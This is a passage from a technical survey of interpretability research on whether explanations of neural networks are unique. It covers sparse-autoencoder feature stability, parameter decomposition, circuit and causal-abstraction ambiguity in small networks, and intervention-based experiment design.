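averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain why researchers usually fix the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise, training could halve every strength and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the description any sparser.

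The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a single feature has a true strength of 2 and λ is 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.5. A popular variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths on each input.

Training a sparse autoencoder rewards sparse descriptions, and the sparsest description may not use the network's own features. Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". An autoencoder can describe "short" with one active feature instead of two by adding the S direction to its direction for "short". Its feature for words starting with S then doesn't activate on "short". Barez and colleagues call this feature absorption.

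*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) identifies three more ways standard sparse autoencoders depart from classical theory. First, the autoencoders allow only positive strengths, so a dictionary often contains pairs of nearly opposite directions, which the theory rules out. Second, researchers usually don't check whether the directions that are active together are as distinct as the theory requires. Third, the encoder is a single matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function, which may be unable to find the sparsest description even with the right dictionary.

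Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders sharing the same dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well but choose different active features on some inputs, as in the example with three directions. They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the strengths are nearly unique. The reconstruction must be accurate, features that are active on the same input or on any two observed inputs must have nearly perpendicular directions, and no feature may be active only when another is. The last condition rules out the "short" example. Their modified autoencoder was more stable than the standard TopK version and had a lower reconstruction error. However, they use "identifiable" to mean that separate training runs agree. Such agreement is necessary for finding a network's true features but does not show that a method has found them.

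### How many features recur when training is repeated

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both autoencoders saw the same activations in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched the two sets of features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, or an angle of about 45 degrees or less. That is a fairly close match, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

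Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on activations from the language model Pythia, changing only the random initial weights, and found that 42 per cent of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them were missing from all the others. Unmatched features could still be easy to interpret. For example, one feature with no close counterpart in a second run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

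Later studies found more agreement, though they measured it differently. Song and colleagues averaged the similarity of matched pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated the chance that each feature would reappear in another run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues counted the features that appeared in all three of their runs (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

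| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% average chance of reappearing |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 active | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64% in all three runs |
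| Lim and colleagues, 256 active | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 3% in all three runs |

Part of the difference comes from dictionary size, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of features grows. They also required the encoder directions to match, while the other studies compared only the decoders. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than the standard version with a penalty, but Song and colleagues found them among the most stable. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most consistent results for each type of autoencoder, so their figures reflect careful tuning rather than a typical run.

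Features can differ between runs and still be accurate. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, the data had 80 true features and the autoencoder had room for 160. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but a similarity of only 0.77 to those from another run. With spare capacity, an autoencoder can represent one true feature in several ways, and different runs learn different ones.

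Disagreement also doesn't prove that there is more than one best solution, because training can get stuck in local optima of the loss, as it did for student networks of the same size as their teacher. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many such optima.

Unstable features, those that fail to recur across runs, seem to matter less. In the GPT-2 experiment, most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones were active. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

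Together, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace (a lower-dimensional part of the activation space) in every run, although their individual directions differed. This resembles the example with two Gaussian features, where the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. A finding about the subspace could therefore be reproducible even when a finding about one of the features is not.

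Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable across training runs than isolated ones, perhaps because training devotes many features to the concepts that matter most. They had expected isolated features to recur most often, because every run would have to find them. Using crowding and five other properties from a single run, they could rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore screen a dictionary without retraining it, but the method predicts only whether a feature will recur, not whether the network uses it.

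### Different dictionaries as equally good descriptions

Many researchers doubt that there is a single correct dictionary to find. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that some features need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder can describe such a shape in several equally valid ways, which would explain some of the variation between runs.

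Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and all times are equally common. An autoencoder could use four directions, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and describe a point at 30 degrees with a strength of 0.87 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Turning all four directions by 45 degrees would still give a perfect reconstruction, with at most two active features per point and the same average penalty, so the data determine the circle but not which four features the autoencoder should use.

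A method that looks for whole shapes might therefore be more consistent. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) used artificial data with known shapes to test one such method, which groups directions into blocks. Over ten runs, a single block almost always recovered shapes such as spheres and helices, but other shapes appeared in only some runs.

The right level of detail can also depend on the purpose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that the features of a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, and that the smaller one misses some information altogether. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses, and Barez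 and colleagues advise researchers to present it as one valid approximation among several.

Song and colleagues reply that a stable description is more useful, because otherwise researchers must reinterpret the features after every training run. Instability matters less for steering a model's behaviour, which requires only one feature that works. But if a researcher searches a dictionary for signs of deception and finds none, instability makes that result much weaker evidence, because another run might have produced such a feature.

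### What activations contain and what the network uses

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary could describe statistical patterns in the activations that the network's later computations ignore. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that methods which analyse activations in isolation are likely to find such patterns, which are features of the activations rather than features of the model.

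Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of the two sparse features from earlier, z₁ + z₂. ICA and dictionary learning would both correctly recover z₁ and z₂ on every run. But the network never uses them separately, so an account of its algorithm in terms of z₁ and z₂ would be misleading. Different parts of a network might also use the same activations differently. If one part responded to an animal's identity and another only to its size, no single list of features would suit both.

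Some of the structure in activations comes from the input and would be there without learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common automatic scores of feature interpretability do not separate trained language models from models with random weights. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of an algorithm the model has learned.

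### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

One response is to analyse the weights, which determine how each layer uses the activations it receives. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method called parameter decomposition, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) developed it further. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a new version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

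W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … = UVᵀ.

Each piece measures the activity along one direction, v, and produces output along another, u.

Researchers know W exactly, but splitting it into a sum of pieces is as ambiguous as h = Dz, because if W = UVᵀ, then W also equals (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible matrix A. For example, a layer that copies two activations unchanged could consist of one piece for each activation. It could also consist of one piece that copies their average to both outputs and another that adds half their difference to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

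Bushnaq and colleagues choose between such alternatives by preferring the one that needs the fewest pieces on each input. If only the first activation is non-zero, the first way of splitting the layer needs one piece and the second needs both. As with activations, the preference disappears if the inputs are Gaussian, because both ways then need both pieces on almost every input. Their method also tests whether it can remove the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the network's output. During training, it searches for the combinations that change the output most.

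This approach partly accounts for what the network uses. If the next layer depends only on z₁ + z₂, one piece that measures the sum is enough on every input, while separate pieces for z₁ and z₂ would both be needed whenever both features are active.

So far, the results are not clearly closer to being unique. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their decomposition with five random seeds and measured how similar each direction was to its closest match in another run. They compared the decomposition with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input.

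| Method | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition, input directions (v) | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, output directions (u) | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Parameter decomposition before training | 0.13 |

Parameter decomposition was slightly more consistent than transcoders trained with the same kind of goal, but much less consistent than transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time. The similarity was 0.28 for whole pieces, which match only if both directions do. This figure is lower partly because the similarity of two pieces is the product of the similarities of their directions.

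The decomposition did seem less sensitive to the number of pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared a small transcoder with one eight times as large, 57 per cent of the small one's features had more than one match in the large one, which suggests they had split. In a similar comparison between two parameter decompositions, the figure was 2.7 per cent. But a method whose runs match poorly will also produce few double matches, so the low figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

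Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. They suggest that many decompositions may describe the network's computation equally faithfully, and they prioritize faithfulness over agreement between runs. Methods of this kind have recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, but for a language model there is no known answer to check the results against.

Combining the two approaches could leave fewer possible decompositions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes activations and weights together, tying each piece of the weights to the activation features it takes as input or produces as output. The method was applied to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times as large as the one Bushnaq and colleagues studied. This constraint rules out some ways of splitting the weights, but the pieces can be only as reproducible as the features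 they are tied to.

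## Competing explanations of a network whose weights are known

Researchers who study a brain circuit usually lack data on some of its neurons, connections and settings. For an artificial network, the weights provide nearly all of this information.

| Source of ambiguity | Brain circuit | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded units | Most experiments record a small fraction of the neurons | Researchers can record every unit |
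| Unknown connections | Few connectomes exist, and they give synapse counts, with errors, rather than strengths | The weights give every connection exactly |
| Unknown unit equations | Ion channels vary between neurons, and neuromodulators change their effects | The code gives each unit's equation |
| Noise | Both the neurons and the recordings are noisy | Any randomness comes from the software, and researchers can usually turn it off |
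| Repeatability | An animal tires and learns, so no trial is an exact repeat | The same input gives the same activations every time |
| Interventions | Stimulation and lesions are hard to limit to chosen cells | Researchers can set any activation or weight to any value, then undo the change |

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long imagined this kind of access to a brain, and many argued that it would still not explain thought. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that we actually have this access to artificial networks, limited only by computing power.

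Even when all the weights are known, nobody can follow a list of millions of them, so researchers need a simpler description of what the network does. In this section, a "mechanism" is such a description, consisting of an algorithm and the parts of the network that carry out each step. Features from sparse autoencoders can differ between training runs, and more than one algorithm can fit the same network, even one with fewer than ten units.

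### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, and 18 connections. Several combinations of simpler logic gates produce XOR. One combination calculates OR (1 if at least one input is 1) and NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1), then outputs 1 only if both results are 1.

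Méloux and colleagues tested the two main strategies that interpretability researchers use. The first is to find a circuit that can do the task by itself, then work out what its units compute. To test this strategy, they deleted everything outside each possible circuit and checked whether the circuit still gave the right answers. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly.

For each circuit, they then looked for readings, each of which assigns a logic gate to every unit. They chose a cut-off for each unit, counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looked for a gate that computes the unit's values from those in the previous layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

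The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it could be running. Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace the activations of some units with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

For example, suppose one unit carries the OR step described above. Given the inputs 0 and 1, the network outputs 1. If the researcher replaces that unit's activation with the value it has when both inputs are 0, OR becomes 0 while NAND stays at 1, so the output should change to 0.

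Méloux and colleagues searched for ways to map the steps of two XOR algorithms onto the network's units. They found 159 "perfect minimal mappings", which passed every interchange test, with at least one for each algorithm. Where one perfect mapping contained another, they counted only one.

XOR has only four possible inputs. Repeating the same tests on them would not reduce these numbers, so the ambiguity is inherent in this kind of test.

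### Larger networks and harder tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches in many other networks. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading.

Part of this growth is combinatorial. A network with two units in each hidden layer has 10 connections, and there are about a thousand ways to choose which to keep. With five units in each layer, there are 40 connections and about a trillion ways.

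Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate as the number of gates rose from one to four, after which the change was no longer significant. Méloux and colleagues had expected the reduction, because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each one. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

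A 2026 conference paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examines when equivalent circuits arise in similar small networks. Wider hidden layers again produced significantly more of them. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness, though they might be expected to leave a single circuit. On simpler tasks, the networks relied on a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. A high count can therefore reflect many versions of one pathway rather than many competing explanations.

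### How many of the explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, most of the explanations they found for XOR are incompatible with one another. But the definition is broad, so the counts probably overstate the disagreement.

A circuit passes the test if it gets four yes-or-no answers right. Only 16 functions of two binary inputs are possible, so the test can't distinguish finely between circuits. Two circuits that agree on all four input pairs might give different outputs when both inputs are 0.5, which the network can also process. Testing such inputs, or comparing exact outputs instead of rounded ones, would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits.

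The ambiguity remained in a more realistic task. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then searched its last few layers, which receive three values from the layers before them, and found 3,209 valid circuits. But this task is still a single yes-or-no distinction, and the three values may carry much the same information about it.

Many of the circuits probably also contain others. If a circuit works and adding a connection doesn't change its answers, the larger circuit counts too, so three optional connections can turn one circuit into eight. Méloux and colleagues excluded this overlap for mappings but not for circuits. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation for having one extra unit. In their experiments, choosing by simplicity did not narrow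 the explanations to one.

The readings also overlap. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, which has two units in each hidden layer. The readings fall into six groups of four. Those within a group give the units the same values on all four possible inputs, and differ only in how a unit would respond to a combination of values that never occurs.

In one group, for example, the units in the first hidden layer compute NAND and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). One reading is that a unit in the next layer takes the OR of these two values, and another is that it copies the NAND value. The readings would disagree only if NOR were 1 and NAND were 0, which is impossible because NAND is always 1 when NOR is.

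The six groups differ only in where they place the cut-offs. The first unit, for instance, has three levels of activation:

| Inputs | Activation of the first unit | Value with a cut-off of −0.003 | Value with a cut-off of 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The lower cut-off makes the unit a NAND gate, and the higher one makes it a NOR gate. Both labels are accurate, and a description with three values per unit would cover both, since the activation shows whether neither, one or both of the inputs are 1. All the disagreement in this circuit comes from forcing graded activations into two categories and from combinations that never occur. Other circuits may be different, since this one had few readings and the average for circuits in the same network was about 1,900.

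The mappings for this network include a similar duplication. Four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the interchange tests, with 12 mappings in total. Two of these four formulas are the same except that one has the negated intermediate values of the other, so their four mappings reduce to two.

The two remaining mappings differ on which of two units carries the OR step. Replacing the activation of either unit changes the output as predicted, so both units matter, but each mapping leaves one out.

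The exact counts are therefore a poor guide to the number of rival explanations. They are also too low in one respect, because the search for readings did not cover gates spread over several units. These problems do not change the main conclusion that the usual tests accept more than one explanation of the same network, including incomplete ones.

### When a network carries out an algorithm

Interchange tests belong to a broader theory called causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The two must match under interventions as well as in normal operation. Let τ be a function that translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

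τ(network's state after intervention i) = algorithm's state after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that the definition allows.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and compare the results.

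In a hand-built network, two units calculate max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃), where x₃ and x₄ are the second pair of inputs. Both units are zero only when the second pair matches. For the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 0, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no. If an experimenter replaces the activations of these two units with those from the inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, where the second pair matches, both become zero and the answer should change to yes.

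In this network, each variable in the algorithm has its own units, which is not always the case. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, requires a separate group of units for each variable.

Trained networks often fail this stricter test because they spread information over many overlapping units. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained on the pairs task, in which researchers could not find separate groups of units for the algorithm's variables. They did find the variables after rotating a layer's activations, which means using weighted sums of units instead of single units.

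Researchers often apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations h. They replace some of the entries in φ(h) with those from another input, then convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹. A popular method called distributed alignment search trains φ so that as many of these interventions as possible produce the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. The share that do so is the interchange-intervention accuracy. This accuracy depends heavily on how flexible φ is allowed to be.

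### Fitting any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any invertible function, essentially any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable and that different inputs give different activations in every layer. It also assumes that some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

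Each input produces its own activations, so an unrestricted φ can identify the input from them, calculate what the algorithm's variables should be, and store those values in separate entries. When an experimenter replaces one of these entries, the new combination may be one that no real input produces. The network doesn't determine how φ⁻¹ should convert such a combination back into activations. A suitable φ⁻¹ can therefore produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts, in which case φ rather than the network is in effect running the algorithm.

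Sutter and colleagues found that they could learn such maps in practice. On the pairs task, a nonlinear map reached over 80 per cent accuracy in untrained networks with random weights.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave the book to", where the right next word is "Ann". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, it fitted models with random weights almost perfectly. It also fitted, less accurately, the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network performs the task.

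Linear maps seemed more informative because, in the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose during training along with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify favouring linear maps, though they find it tempting. They see no principled way to choose between a simple map and a more accurate but more complex one without an assumption about how networks encode information.

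However, their nonlinear maps did badly on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, although they worked on new sentences with familiar names. This suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names instead of capturing a general procedure.

Geiger and colleagues see this kind of generalisation as key to a good explanation. They accept the theorem, and they would say that a network carries out an algorithm even if the only map between the two is very complex, because the map still shows how to control the network's output. But they argue that such a map may explain very little. If a child solves the pairs task by checking each pair and comparing the results, the same algorithm should predict the child's answers when the objects are new, such as arrows pointing up or down. A map built around the original objects might not extend to the new ones.

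### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting φ to linear maps makes spurious explanations harder to find but does not rule them out. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations and make them look like a single causal variable.

Suppose direction u records the gender of a sentence's subject but does not affect the verb that follows, while a positive value along direction v makes the verb plural. For "the man", u = −2 and v = −1. For "the woman", u = 2 and v = −1. Both subjects correctly get a singular verb.

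Suppose an alignment map uses u + v as its variable and keeps u − v fixed. For "the man", u + v is −3 and u − v is −1. For "the woman", u + v is 1. Changing the sum for "the man" from −3 to 1 gives u = 0 and v = 1, so the verb becomes plural. In this test, gender appears to control whether the verb is plural, although the network never uses gender in this way.

Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible example in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that can add two-digit numbers. A proposed algorithm for addition includes a variable that records whether to carry a one. In 27 + 64 = 91, removing the carry should change the answer to 81. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation could often produce this effect. The map linked a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one to a direction that shifts the answer by ten.

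Yet removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only slightly, from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Its addition hardly seems to depend on these directions, although other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss.

Spurious features are a separate problem from non-uniqueness, since an explanation could be the only one to pass a test and still be wrong. But they also make non-uniqueness worse by increasing the number of explanations that pass.

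### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found that signals in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their examples include sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, causal abstraction and probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property from a network's activations.

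In one demonstration, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

Unlike the salmon result, the probe's success need not be due to chance, because even a random network responds differently to different words, and the words in a review carry information about its sentiment. But this success doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise sentiment.

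Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained network's result is clearly different. For probes, this check removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the size of the remaining effects. But they consider it a very weak test, because an explanation can pass it and still be wrong.

They trace most of these failures to non-identifiability. If many explanations fit equally well, small choices in the method determine which one a researcher finds, and that explanation may not hold for new inputs. This diagnosis fits circuits and alignment maps better than probes. Testing whether a classifier can read sentiment from a set of activations gives a definite answer. The error is to conclude from a positive result that the network uses that information.

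Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher can measure exactly how much changing one component alters a network's output, but a large effect does not prove that the mechanism is located in that component, because other components may be able to produce the same behaviour.

### A fully recorded microprocessor

Even if only one explanation fits, researchers may not have a method that can find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the processor of an early Atari games console, a system that engineers already understand. They had a complete map of the connections between its 3,510 transistors and could simulate every transistor's state while the processor started each of three games.

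They first removed each transistor in turn, as in a lesion study. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that matter for some games and not for others, so it would be misleading to call one a Donkey Kong transistor because only that game stopped without it.

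Other methods gave results that were partly right but not very informative:

- The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it.
- A method that infers influence from timing correctly found that the registers, which store numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. In one game, it missed the influence in the other direction.
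- Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns revealed the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. It did not reveal how the processor carries out instructions.

Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on the naive use of these methods. They simulated only the start of each game and could not isolate a single operation, such as addition, though they say doing so could have made the lesions more meaningful. A brain also differs from a processor in many ways, but several of these differences should make the processor easier to analyse.

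The study is strong evidence that complete data do not guarantee understanding. It does not demonstrate non-identifiability, because engineers have a correct account of the processor and the study does not suggest that a rival account fits equally well. Researchers need better methods of analysis when they cannot find the right explanation, and further tests when several explanations pass the existing ones.

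### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

Some researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. In the XOR study, Méloux and colleagues cite an earlier debate about alignment maps, in which Makelov and colleagues argued that interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network works. Wu and colleagues replied in part that the explanations still allow researchers to predict and control the network. If prediction and control are the goal, any explanation that allows them may be good enough.

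Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what researchers want to do with it. Suppose a network has two circuits, each able to produce some unwanted behaviour on its own. A researcher who knows about only one could use it to predict the behaviour, but removing it would not stop the behaviour, because the other circuit would take over. The *Dead Salmons* paper describes a similar effect, in which disabling components that seem important does not change what a network does. To stop the behaviour, the researcher would need to know about both circuits, but would not need to decide which is the "true" explanation.

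Another reply is that stricter criteria could narrow the set of explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component. For XOR, this requirement would count against a mapping that includes only one of the two units that carry the OR step. Geiger and colleagues favour testing explanations on new kinds of input. They cite evidence that finding an algorithm's variables inside a language model helps predict whether the model will succeed on variations of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

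Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues offer a general way to describe these choices. Researchers should specify which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error.

In the XOR example, the questions are what the network outputs for each of four inputs, the candidates are all the possible circuits, and 85 of them answer every question correctly. Asking what happens when a particular unit is disabled would probably distinguish between many of these circuits, but a wider range of questions can require an impractical number of experiments. Other researchers are developing statistical tests for claims about circuits, which would at least show how uncertain those claims are.

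A third possibility is that several descriptions are true at once because they apply at different levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a program that trains a network by stochastic gradient descent, a general method that adjusts the weights in small steps. A more detailed description would specify the exact rule for choosing each step, and both would be correct. Similarly, the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition are different procedures at one level but versions of the same procedure at a more abstract one.

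Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such harmless differences from the XOR study by considering only explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. They did not fully succeed, since a unit with three levels of activation can accurately be called both a NAND gate and a NOR gate.

They also compare the problem to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian. The two describe motion with different quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agreed about the result of every possible experiment, there might be nothing left to discover about which was right. But if they predict different results for even one change to the network, at most one can be right about that change, and researchers who have the weights can test them by making it.

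## Using interventions to decide between mechanisms

An intervention can distinguish two mechanisms that produce identical observations if it would affect them differently. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues give an example in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, using two brain areas, A and B, that are either both active or both silent on every trial. In a feedforward circuit, an outside input activates A, and A always activates B. In a recurrent circuit, each area has its own outside input, and either area, when active, always activates the other.

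Suppose the input to the feedforward circuit arrives on 75 per cent of trials, and the recurrent circuit's two inputs each arrive independently on 50 per cent. The recurrent circuit is silent only when both its inputs are absent, which happens on 25 per cent of trials. Both circuits are therefore active on 75 per cent of trials, and no amount of observation can distinguish them. A third circuit, in which A and B are unconnected but share an input that arrives on 75 per cent of trials, would produce the same activity.

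| Intervention | What the experimenter measures | Feedforward | Recurrent | Shared input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | How often both areas are active | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Force A off | How often B is active | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Force A on | How often B is active | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Force B off | How often A is active | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Force B on | How often A is active | 75% | 100% | 75% |

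The circuits differ in how one area behaves when something outside the circuit controls the other, which never happens on an ordinary trial. Forcing A off is the best choice because each circuit would then produce a different result. Forcing A on can't distinguish the feedforward circuit from the recurrent one, and forcing B on or off can't distinguish the feedforward circuit from the shared-input circuit. An experimenter can work this out from the candidate models before the experiment.

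In this section, "mechanism" means a system's dynamics, including how it responds when an experimenter changes part of it. For language models, it means part of the algorithm, namely which components carry a particular piece of information.

### How much evidence each trial provides

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of what such experiments can establish. The theory takes a claim, such as "B influences A", and compares the true mechanism with every mechanism in which the claim is false.

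Suppose the recurrent circuit is the true one and the feedforward circuit is the only rival. With B forced off, A is active on 50 per cent of trials, while the rival predicts 75 per cent. A trial on which A is active favours the rival by a factor of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and a trial on which A is silent favours the truth by a factor of 0.5/0.25 = 2. The average evidence per trial, on a logarithmic scale, is

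0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.14.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. He and colleagues use it to define the information distance from the true mechanism θ to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false:

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ].

Here Pₐ(θ) is the distribution of results that θ produces under intervention a, and wₐ is the share of trials that use this intervention. The minimum finds the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum finds the best way to divide the trials between interventions.

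If D* is zero, some rival gives the same results under every available intervention, or rivals come arbitrarily close to doing so. A procedure that asserts false claims at most 5 per cent of the time will then assert this true one at most 5 per cent of the time too, however many trials it uses. If D* is positive, a procedure that is sure to assert the claim eventually, with an error rate of at most α, needs at least

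ln(1/α) / D*

trials on average. The reason is that it must collect ln(1/α) of evidence against the nearest rival, and each trial supplies at most D* on average. For an error rate of 5 per cent, ln(1/α) is about 3. Forcing B off would therefore take at least 21 trials on average. Forcing B on would take about 10, and forcing A off only about two, because the feedforward circuit is ruled out the first time that B is active.

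The best division of trials among interventions depends on the true mechanism, which the experimenter doesn't know. He and colleagues prove that not knowing it adds little to the number of trials needed when the error rate α is very small. The experimenter can re-estimate the mechanism after each trial and favour the interventions that best distinguish the current estimate from the alternatives. In one simulation with a more typical error rate of about 5 per cent, this strategy used 4.65 times the theoretical minimum number of trials, while dividing trials equally used 11 times the minimum.

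A zero D* corresponds to structural non-identifiability of the claim, and a very small D* to practical non-identifiability.

### Two hidden units and one intervention

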